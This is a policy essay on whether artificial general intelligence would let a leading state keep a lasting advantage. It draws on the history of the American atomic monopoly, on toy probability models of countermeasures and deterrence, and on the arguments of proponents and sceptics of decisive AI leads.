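# Whether AGI would break the historical pattern of eroding technological advantages

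## How technological leads have eroded, and why AGI might differ

A state that leads its rivals in an important technology can fight, produce or spy in ways they cannot. Most such advantages have shrunk as rivals invented the same technology, stole it, found ways to counter it, or caught up while the leading state was still working out how to use it. Analysts disagree about whether this pattern would hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as humans.

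*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, describes two views of AGI. On the first, AGI would transform economies but spread as earlier technologies did: followers would invest, imitate and close the gap, and the main uncertainty is how long they would take. On the second, the leader could make its advantage permanent. Sytsma criticises both sides for often arguing from intuition. The historical record is a better place to start, though it only partly settles the question.

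### Four routes of erosion

Independent invention is easiest when the underlying science is public, only the engineering is secret, and someone has already shown that the technology works. Theft lets a rival reach the same result with fewer failed attempts.

Countermeasures are weapons, tactics or defences that reduce the value of a rival's technology without copying it. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how both armies in Ukraine set out decoys that mimic the visual, radar and thermal signatures of real equipment, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them. The decoys make the enemy's guided missiles less useful, even though the missiles fly as well as before.

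Finally, the holder of a lead may fail to exploit it in time because it has too few of the new weapons, no organisation trained to use them, or no wish to do what they make possible. Leads in civilian technologies can also go unexploited. The same essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that broad technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through economies, and that a state's ability to absorb them at scale often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

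### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American lead had looked unusually safe. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The Soviet Union was the only other country with a plausible combination of motive and resources, and the war had wrecked much of its industry. Despite these American advantages, all four routes of erosion were open.

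The physics behind the atomic bomb was never secret. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project existed, and according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, any well-read physicist could then see the basis for a chain reaction. Secrecy itself tipped off Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, who noticed that British and American papers on fission had dried up and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. Hiroshima then removed the largest remaining doubt, which was whether a bomb could work. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an article in the CIA's own journal, calls this certainty an "incalculable" Soviet advantage.

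Theft helped the Soviet bomb programme a good deal more. Soviet intelligence learned of British and American interest in an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the organisation that built it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Theoretical Division of the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on detailed design information. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, supplied material that confirmed it, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on what he could. *The fourth atomic spy*, by the laboratory's historians Carr and McGehee (2021), adds Oscar Seborer, whose espionage became public only in 2019. The first Soviet bomb had virtually the same design as the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico.

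Espionage saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months, according to OSTI; Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* credits Fuchs alone with a year or two. The historian John Earl Haynes explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets learned which approaches had failed and never had to try them. He is also sure that they would have built a bomb without any spies, only later and at greater cost. If espionage saved one to two years, the US monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1950 or 1951, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

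Even at the time, people disagreed about which secrets mattered most. Groves guarded the most technical ones, while his critics argued that knowing the general outline of the American programme would save a rival more time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that looks for lessons in the episode, reports that Gordin thought the critics were closer to the truth.

Before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, it could counter the American one by threatening Europe with its army. American planners doubted that they could stop a Red Army assault there without a devastating atomic response. Moscow also bluffed about its own progress, with foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov declaring in November 1947, almost two years before the Soviet test, that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin interprets such hints as a way to deter a pre-emptive American strike.

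During its nuclear monopoly, the United States never had as many warheads as its planners thought they would need to defeat the Soviet Union. They estimated about 400, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1947 the armed forces lacked trained teams to assemble even the few they had. The Army Air Forces also shrank from 243 groups in March 1945 to a low of 48, many of them unfit for combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air*. The stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, when it reached 438, about two years after the monopoly ended.

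The West was unwilling, as well as unable, to exploit its nuclear lead. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) observes in an essay on the atomic spies that the West was not inclined to use this window for risky expansion, let alone preventive war. It is hard to say how much weight to give this. A government with 13 bombs and nobody to assemble them had little temptation to act, so its restraint is weak evidence about what a better-armed leader would do.

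### What the forecasters expected

American officials and scientists knew that the monopoly would probably end and tried hard to predict when, but most of the dates they guessed were too late.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September to November 1945 | Three different ranges, from 5 years at the shortest to 20 at the longest |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
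| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years, so about 1951 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb. Few people underestimated how long the Soviets would take, though Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed two years in December 1945.

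Gordin finds that the people with the most access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviet Union would take the longest to build an atomic bomb. Groves knew about the uranium supply and how hard the industrial work had been. He was right that both would hold the Soviets back, since ore shortages and the state of Soviet industry slowed the project most. But he underestimated Stalin's ability to get around these problems by starving the civilian economy, sending prospectors across Central Asia and stripping factories from eastern Europe.

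The CIA made a related mistake with better evidence. Its analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore on Soviet territory. But a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Total American production was three to five tons a year, and calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal. The shipments implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. According to Steury, the analysts gave the surveys more weight than the calcium shipments, although by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

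The bottleneck did delay the follower, but the people who understood it best overestimated it. We can't tell from one case how often that happens. Gordin adds that this forecast was easy compared with forecasts about AGI, because the Americans had only one adversary to watch and one technology to consider, which they already knew in every detail.

### A tendency and not a law

Some technological leads have lasted. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2018) gives the best-known explanation. It argues that weapons have become exponentially more complex since the late nineteenth century, and that this has hindered imitation more than globalisation and modern communications have helped it. International relations theorists had generally assumed an "advantage of backwardness", in which rising states let the leader pay for research and then copy the results cheaply.

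They contrast Imperial Germany, which built a big-gun battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which struggled a century later to match American stealth fighters even though it could use reverse engineering and cyber-espionage. In War on the Rocks, they explain that a modern aircraft can fail through any of countless small, subtle faults, and that its software runs to millions of lines. They cite a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines, or 5,900 per million. Stolen drawings don show where these defects are or how to fix them, because that knowledge is held by engineers who have spent years finding and fixing them.

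The argument drew a published exchange with Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), and it applies only partly to AI. Developing a frontier model, like developing a fighter, takes a large organisation with a lot of unwritten know-how. But the finished model is a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Someone who steals that file can run the model on any sufficient supply of chips, whereas a thief with the drawings of a jet engine must still learn to build one.

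### What counts as a lead

Definitions of AGI differ in detail. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection edited by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), found that most include performance at or beyond human level on tasks that matter, a general scope and some degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some arguments about lasting leads require only AGI, while others implicitly require superintelligence.

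A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from having a technology before others do. Sytsma uses the term only for a time-limited head start, though in wider use the advantage may also be lasting. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in the debate about superintelligence, uses it to mean a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The United States was not close to having such an advantage in 1947, even though it was the only country with atomic bombs.

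Much of the confusion about technological leads comes from treating three questions as one: whether the leader stays ahead, whether any single advance stays exclusive, and whether the lead is ever large enough to be decisive. In the early nuclear age, each question had a different answer.

The United States had a larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union throughout the period from 1950 to 1967. Its stockpile grew from 299 warheads to a peak of 31,255 in those years, according to NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). Yet no single advance stayed exclusive. The American monopoly on the fission bomb lasted four years. The first Soviet thermonuclear weapon followed the first American hydrogen test by nine months, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, though with a much smaller yield. The American lead was never decisive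 in Bostrom's sense.

Evidence on one of these questions is therefore of little use in answering the others. If followers copy every new AI model within months, no advance stays exclusive, but the leader may still always be ahead. A lead that would have vanished in two years could still be decisive if the leader does something irreversible in the first year.

Lead time and capability gap also need separating. Lead time is how long the follower takes to reach the level the leader has now. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. If the follower moves along the same path some months behind, the two are linked by the pace of progress:

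capability gap ≈ rate of progress × lead time

If a leader stays one year ahead while progress speeds up tenfold, the gap grows from one year's worth of progress at the old pace to ten. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of twelve missile submarines now on order would still not have had its first deployment.

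People who agree on the length of a lead can still disagree about how much it matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of mere months could be decisive, because if progress is fast enough, those months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that no level of AI gives a country supremacy just for reaching it a week early, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its systems always remain nearly as good as American ones.

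A leader in AGI might not know how far ahead it is or how long its lead will last, because rivals' progress is hard to observe from outside. In 1949, American and British aircraft caught fallout from the Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. According to the Modern War Institute essay, a comparable way to detect superintelligence is unlikely to exist.

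### Four claims about AGI

The case for treating AGI as an exception rests on four separate claims, about its generality, self-improvement, ability to devise countermeasures, and speed. Each is meant to explain how AGI could block one of the ways technological leads erode, though the claims about generality and countermeasures address the same one.

Because AGI is general, it would improve work in every field that depends on thinking, from weapons design to logistics and code-breaking. A rival can counter one new weapon with a jammer or a decoy, but would find it much harder to counter improvements in every field at once. This would protect a lead only if the improvements arrived together and the rival did not already have a single countermeasure that worked against most of them, as a nuclear arsenal might.

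The claim about AI-devised countermeasures concerns a later stage of the same route, after the rival has found an answer. The leader's AGI would then work on a reply, and the rival's engineers would have to start again. For this to work, a reply must exist, and the leader must design, build and field it before the rival moves on. Some defences may be cheaper than anything that defeats them.

Self-improvement could help a leader stay ahead of rivals who develop AGI independently. AGI could do AI research to help build better AGI, so by the time a follower had worked out last year's system, the leader would have used that system to build another. This feedback loop would have to be strong enough to outweigh the follower's usual advantage of knowing what works, and it would have to continue as the easier discoveries ran out. It would offer much less protection against theft. A stolen model would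 become outdated if the leader kept improving its own, but a thief could start the same loop with a stolen model that can do AI research. Situational Awareness warns of this risk and predicts that China will be able to match American capabilities unless the laboratories improve their security.

AGI's speed would preserve a lead only if it also helped the leader act in time. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had nuclear weapons technology, but it built its arsenal too late to exploit that advantage. An AGI leader would need to shorten the time between having a capability and having it built, deployed and ready, and to shorten it by more than the follower shortens the time it needs to catch up. That depends on factories and armies as much as on software. Even with that speed, a government that does not want to coerce or disarm its rivals will not do so.

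Aschenbrenner is the most prominent proponent of the view that these claims are all true. Pruet and colleagues group the scenario *AI 2027* with *Situational Awareness* as works in which even a small initial lead could become decisive. Tom Davidson stresses a slower path, in which one country's faster growth makes it dominant through the size of its economy alone.

Among the sceptics, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects counter-innovation, nuclear weapons and the limits of military force to keep first-mover advantages small. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that states would remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation even with AGI. Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape and follow the path of earlier innovations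 that were not themselves weapons. Sytsma takes neither side, since early leads in the RAND model fade under some assumptions about feedback and diffusion and compound under others.

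## Generality across domains and the limits of piecemeal countermeasures

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that a great power can fall behind in an important technology and still preserve the military balance through its strengths elsewhere, as he argues the United States could if it trailed in stealth or hypersonic missiles. He makes an exception for superintelligence, because a country without it would trail in every field.

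Most earlier military advantages lay in one weapon or one domain. Stealth aircraft weaken a rival's air defences but do nothing to its submarines, its codes or its factories. The rival can look for a better radar, or it can spend the money on submarines instead. AGI would supply skilled mental work that its holder could apply to any field. Cyber operations, sensing, weapons design, logistics, intelligence and production would improve together. A rival that countered the new sensors would still face the leader's other improvements, and switching to another domain would not help if the leader had improved there too.

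The improvements would have to arrive together, and each would have to be large enough to put rivals at a serious disadvantage. Generality does not guarantee large improvements, since a system could be slightly useful in every field without being decisive in any of them.

### Aschenbrenner's version and Bostrom's

Aschenbrenner pictures billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working around the clock. Their research would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories would use it to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a lead of two or three decades in ordinary technologies such as sensors, munitions and aircraft would be decisive, and cites the defeat of Iraq in 1991. He grants that nobody knows where the limits of science lie or how much friction would slow this progress.

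Bostrom (2003) argues in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence is "not just another technology" that would add a little to what people can do. It would be better than humans at research in practically every field, so it would quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including very powerful computers and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". Software also costs almost nothing to copy once the hardware exists, so there could soon be many such minds. For these reasons, among others, Bostrom warns against predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other breakthroughs.

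His later book *Superintelligence* breaks this general ability into parts. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI need not start with all six, because it could use one to develop another. For example, a system that was very good at AI research might give itself better social skills.

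Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. A state whose AI was somewhat better than its rival's at all six abilities would have no superpowers in this sense, and a leader a few months ahead might well be in that position.

If AGI only matches skilled humans, the leader's advantage across fields has to come from having far more AI engineers in each field, not better ones. How many it can run depends on its supply of chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend both on how capable AI systems are and on how many chips a country has to run them. Chips being used to plan supply routes can't design torpedoes at the same time, so a leader short of chips would have to choose which fields to be strong in, as governments already choose what to fund.

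### Ten threats or one deterrent

A toy model helps to explain why proponents and sceptics reach such different conclusions. Suppose the leader's AI produces ten separate threats, such as a way into the rival's power grid, a better submarine detector and a new kind of drone. The rival has a 0.9 chance of countering each one. The outcomes are independent, so success against one threat leaves the odds on the others unchanged. If a single failure is fatal, the rival has to succeed ten times out of ten:

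0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A rival that is very good at countermeasures is therefore safe only about 35 per cent of the time. To be safe 90 per cent of the time, it would need about a 99 per cent chance of countering each threat.

Now suppose that the rival can ignore the threats because it has three independent deterrents, each able to do damage that the leader would not accept. Each has only an even chance of surviving the leader's best efforts. The rival is safe unless it loses all three:

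1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875

The rival is safe 87.5 per cent of the time, although each deterrent is much less reliable than each countermeasure was, because it needs only one deterrent to work but needed every countermeasure to work.

The world may not closely resemble either case. States often lose contests and carry on, so one failure in ten is rarely fatal. If the rival can survive any two failures, its chance of surviving all ten threats rises from 35 to 93 per cent. The deterrent case, by contrast, overstates the rival's security, because a deterrent protects only those interests for which the rival could credibly threaten to use it.

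Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance. The ten-threat calculation applies to a struggle over shipping lanes or client states, where nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war. The three-deterrent calculation applies to an attempt at conquest. As long as its nuclear forces survived, a follower could keep losing contests over shipping lanes and client states and still be in little danger of conquest.

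Independence is the shakiest assumption, and dropping it moves the two results in opposite directions.

| What the rival must do | Chance of success if outcomes are independent | Chance of success if outcomes all go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Counter all ten threats, at 0.9 each | 35% | 90% |
| Keep at least one of three deterrents, at 0.5 each | 87.5% | 50% |

If all ten threats rely on the same data links, one good jammer might stop them all. Similarly, three deterrents are no better than one if a single advance in sensing exposes submarines, mobile launchers and bombers alike. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an advance that defeats all three deterrents, while each deterrent taken alone still has an even chance of being defeated overall. The rival then keeps at least one deterrent about 68 per cent of the time.

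Much of the dispute about generality is about which failures would be correlated. Tracking a quiet submarine, finding a truck-mounted missile and shooting down a warhead are different physical problems, and a human research programme could solve one without making progress on the others. But an AGI that could solve one would be more likely to solve the rest. This is a reason to think the 87.5 per cent figure is too high, though we can't work out from it how far to lower the figure.

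### General intelligence in particular machines

An AGI would fight through drones, sensors, radios and missiles, and Weisiger argues that a rival can counter these one at a time. In Ukraine, both sides have used targeted jamming and netting against drones, and netting works without outwitting the drone's controller. Weisiger also expects firepower between peer militaries to be so heavy that no system would survive long at the front. The leading state would have to keep replacing its best equipment, so the rate of resupply would limit what its AGI could achieve.

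Weisiger thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin in cyber operations, but he expects limits there too. Militaries keep some critical computers disconnected from any outside network, which is called an air gap, and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get past it. An attacker can sometimes carry malicious software across on a USB stick, but that requires a person on site.

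Weisiger also argues from game theory that militaries learn to be unpredictable, which limits how much intelligence can gain. In a game where each side picks left or right and the attacker wins if the picks match, a defender who picks at random holds even a perfect strategist to winning half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had spotted the main attack sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

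However, random choices protect a defender only while they stay hidden, because a leader that could see what the defender had chosen would not need to guess. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information. Anne Neuberger, whom they quote, worries that enemies will find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate.

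This suggests a better case for generality than a count of threats, because improvements in different fields could reinforce one another. Better intelligence locates the jammers, better production replaces the drones lost to nets, and better logistics gets the replacements to the front. The limit on resupply that Weisiger describes is a production problem, which Aschenbrenner expects AGI to solve. The objection is therefore strongest in the years before the leader's factories can build its new designs in quantity.

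### Uneven capability

The argument depends on AI improving in many fields at about the same time, and there is good evidence that it does. Pruet and colleagues report that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks together. If that continues, whoever crosses one important threshold first will also be first to cross many others.

Recent work spans many fields. Between 26 October and 6 November 2026, OpenAI published results on the Kakeya conjecture, a geometry problem about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. It also described a system that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and generated patches for them. Each flaw could have let a user with limited access gain greater control of the machine. Other publications from those two weeks covered mechanical design, circuit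 boards and laboratory biology.

Performance across these fields is much less even. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

How developers train models helps explain the gap. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem for which someone can measure success, given enough data and computing power. A model can practise writing proofs or programs repeatedly and have each attempt checked automatically, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research question was worth asking.

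OpenAI's measurements of its own research show fast progress and large gaps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. But the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test that kind of code, so success must depend on more than whether the work can be verified, perhaps also on the size and complexity of the surrounding system. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still regards humans as central to AI development.

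Biology has a similar gap. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at a certain moment and had to commit to the next step. The researchers scored it on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

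With only 20 tasks, the scores are imprecise, and a laboratory's own decision is not always the best one. More interestingly, one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. The agents were weak at judging what mattered, which developers might fix faster than a gap in knowledge.

Routine laboratory work is also messier than most tests of it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* cites failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on published charts may miss.

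Military tasks also differ in how easily their results can be checked. It is usually clear whether a network intrusion has succeeded or a decrypted message is readable. Submarine detection is harder to practise, because a navy has few confirmed recordings of its rival's quietest boats. Deception, alliance politics and grand strategy have no correct answers to check against. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a related distinction. They class the design of military drones as a tame technical problem, and securing supply chains or reshaping a military around AI as "wicked" problems, with unclear requirements and side effects that keep creating new difficulties.

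If the leader's gains arrive field by field, the rival can concentrate on each in turn. If the extra time and attention raise its chance of countering each threat from 90 to 97 per cent, its chance of getting through all ten rises from 35 to 74 per cent. Spreading out the threats without improving the rival's chance against each one would leave the overall figure at 35 per cent.

Proponents can reply that a system with such gaps is not yet AGI, so the weaknesses of 2026 are those of its precursors. That is correct, but the period before AGI still matters. Pruet and colleagues single out "spiky AI", which has extraordinary ability in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, as a case of special interest for security. A rival that counters these abilities one at a time gets years of practice and warning before the leader is strong in every domain.

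A follower that planned around a known weakness in the leader's AI could discover too late that the weakness had gone. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete doubled in seven months. The evaluation group METR also finds, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

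### How much power intelligence buys

Even progress in every field might add only a little power in each. Bostrom traces human dominance over other animals to a small expansion in mental abilities. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that brain size grew much more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the one between an elephant and a mouse.

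One participant in the reading group suggested that humans became powerful because they got better at passing on knowledge, not because individuals got cleverer. AI systems may also be very good at storing and sharing what they learn, which weakens this explanation as support for sceptics.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a common example of overwhelming superiority. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Readers argued over this case in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). Some stressed that a few hundred men had twice defeated empires of millions. Others answered that European diseases had contributed heavily to these defeats, and that many discontented local people had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AGI could recruit human factions in the same way.

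Kokotajlo's reply deals with the allies but not the diseases, which the Spanish neither planned nor controlled. The example shows that a broad set of advantages can be decisive, but it can't show that superior technology alone would have been enough.

### Shared dependencies

A general system gives the leader many capabilities through one set of models, data centres and power supplies. A rival that could not counter ten threats separately might therefore interfere with their common source. If it has a 30 per cent chance of disabling that source before any of the threats takes effect, its chance of surviving all ten rises from 35 to 54 per cent, even if no individual countermeasure improves. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on the relative ease of sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by strikes on data centres.

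The model can be a shared weak point even if nobody attacks the buildings that house it. Weisiger expects a military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated adversary could find and exploit, especially while the system is new. Bostrom observes that AI can be copied at almost no cost, but this becomes a drawback when every copy has the same blind spots. A trick that fools the model in a surveillance drone may also fool it at headquarters, whereas human staffs don't usually all make the same mistake at once.

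The leader could reduce these risks by spreading its data centres out, keeping spare copies of the weights and using several different models. Each precaution would reduce efficiency, require more chips or give spies more places to steal from.

Some capabilities stop depending on a data centre once the research is done. A missile that an AGI designed last year will fly just as well if the data centre loses power tomorrow. Cyber operations, logistics and live intelligence analysis would suffer much more, because they need the AI to keep running. Attacking the data centre is therefore most useful before the leader has turned its AI's work into finished weapons. A follower that relied on its own AI would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack by the leader.

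### The comparison with electricity

Electricity and the internet were also general-purpose technologies, and both spread around the world. The first countries to electrify did not keep their rivals behind permanently, so breadth alone does not make a lead permanent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology, a category that for them includes even transformative general-purpose technologies like these.

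This offers followers only limited comfort. Pruet and colleagues observe that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often altered the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, which commercial ships used to find their longitude, also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine then extended Europe's military reach further. These technologies eventually spread, but that did little to help the people whom European forces reached first.

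Bostrom would reply that electricity can power a laboratory but cannot do the research. Countries got most of the benefit of electricity by copying another's power stations, but a country that copied one AGI-designed weapon would still lack the AGI, which would already be designing the next one. This difference is real, but it makes the lead last only if new designs keep coming faster than rivals can copy or counter them.

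Organisations would also have to absorb what the AI produced. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that cannot assimilate AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, a tool OpenAI first designed for software developers, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. A general tool can evidently spread from one profession to another within months. But access to Codex did not lead to equal use of it. Almost everyone inside OpenAI used it, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

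Generality makes this problem bigger for the leader. A government can exploit a better fighter aircraft mainly by changing its air force, but to exploit AGI in every domain it has to change its air force, navy, intelligence agencies, supply system and arms industry at the same time. AGI could do much of the planning for these reforms, but officials would still have to accept them and hand over authority.

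In the discussion KatjaGrace opened, AI researcher Paul Christiano thought very fast changes in capability could give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to consider AI exceptional. On his view, breadth matters mainly when it comes with speed, because a slower advance across every field would leave rivals time to adapt in each.

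## AI that devises countermeasures for the leader

Rivals who have time to adapt to a new weapon normally develop a countermeasure, but the leader can then look for a way to counter that, and the cycle repeats. Weisiger points out that success drives this process, because whatever gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, as drones did in Ukraine.

AGI might let the leader stay ahead of its rivals permanently. It could predict a rival's likely countermeasures, design ways to defeat them before the rival deploys them, and search the leader's own systems for security holes. The rival would then keep spending money on countermeasures that were obsolete by the time they were ready. AGI might also help the leader hinder rival AI projects, for instance by sabotage.

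### Speed through the cycle

Suppose that whichever side fielded the latest measure has the upper hand until the other side fields an answer. If the follower takes F months to answer and the leader takes L, the leader has the upper hand for this share of the time:

F / (F + L)

If two sides take turns countering each other's systems, equally fast sides each hold the advantage half the time, while a leader that responds three times as fast as its rival holds it three quarters of the time. The leader can also improve its systems without waiting for the follower to respond. If it can field three improvements while the follower develops one countermeasure, it may have already replaced the system that the countermeasure was meant to defeat.

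AI speeds up design more than manufacturing, though. Suppose the follower needs six months to design a countermeasure and twelve to build and deploy it. If the leader's AGI designs ten times faster but its factories are no quicker, the leader takes 12.6 months and the follower 18. The leader then has the upper hand 59 per cent of the time, not much better than parity. If the countermeasure is software that takes two weeks to install, the leader takes 1.1 months and the follower 6.5, and the leader has the upper hand 86 per cent of the time. The argument is therefore much more convincing for code and electronic warfare than for submarines.

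Foresight could help with hardware too, because a leader that guesses the rival's next countermeasure can start building a response early. But if the rival has five plausible countermeasures and the leader can afford to build responses to only two, the rival can pick at random and meet a prepared response only 40 per cent of the time. AGI might design all five responses cheaply without reducing the cost of building them.

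The leader also has to test its answers to the rival's countermeasures. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists the inability to test in the real world as one of the obstacles to a disarming nuclear strike. The leader faces a milder version of this problem. If the rival has not built a countermeasure yet, the leader can test its answer only against a guess at what the rival will build.

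### Weisiger's case against superior intelligence

Weisiger distinguishes two advantages AGI might have over people, smarter decisions and faster ones, and thinks both would help less than one might expect.

Even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose to opponents who randomise, as in the game of left and right. Any strategy can be defeated, and even the winner of a war suffers losses.

Some defences also leave little for intelligence to exploit. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out under cover, combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time. "All the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense," Weisiger writes. An AGI that could simulate the battle accurately might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

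Speed looks more promising, and he concedes that fast drone swarms could overwhelm local defences. But he expects the other side to respond with counter-innovations, as in Ukraine. Many of the benefits of speed should also be available from AI well short of AGI, so a follower with good but inferior systems would already have them. He thinks the gap would widen most between modern militaries and those that have not adopted AI at all, and that a leader would gain less against an advanced opponent.

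### Winning without being perfect

A proponent can accept that AGI would often lose and still expect it to come out ahead. Suppose the leader's intelligence detects the defender's random choice one time in five and the leader guesses the rest of the time. It then wins 60 per cent of its contests:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

A side with a 60 per cent chance of winning each contest has about an 85 per cent chance of winning most of 25 independent contests, and about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of 101. A small edge is enough if the leader can use it repeatedly and survive the contests it loses.

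An edge of this kind helps a leader more in repeated contests, such as cyber operations, espionage and skirmishes, than in an invasion. The German plan of 1940 risked an army on a single deception, and an attack like that with a 60 per cent chance of success has a 40 per cent chance of disaster. But the follower can learn from repeated contests, which would erode the leader's edge over time.

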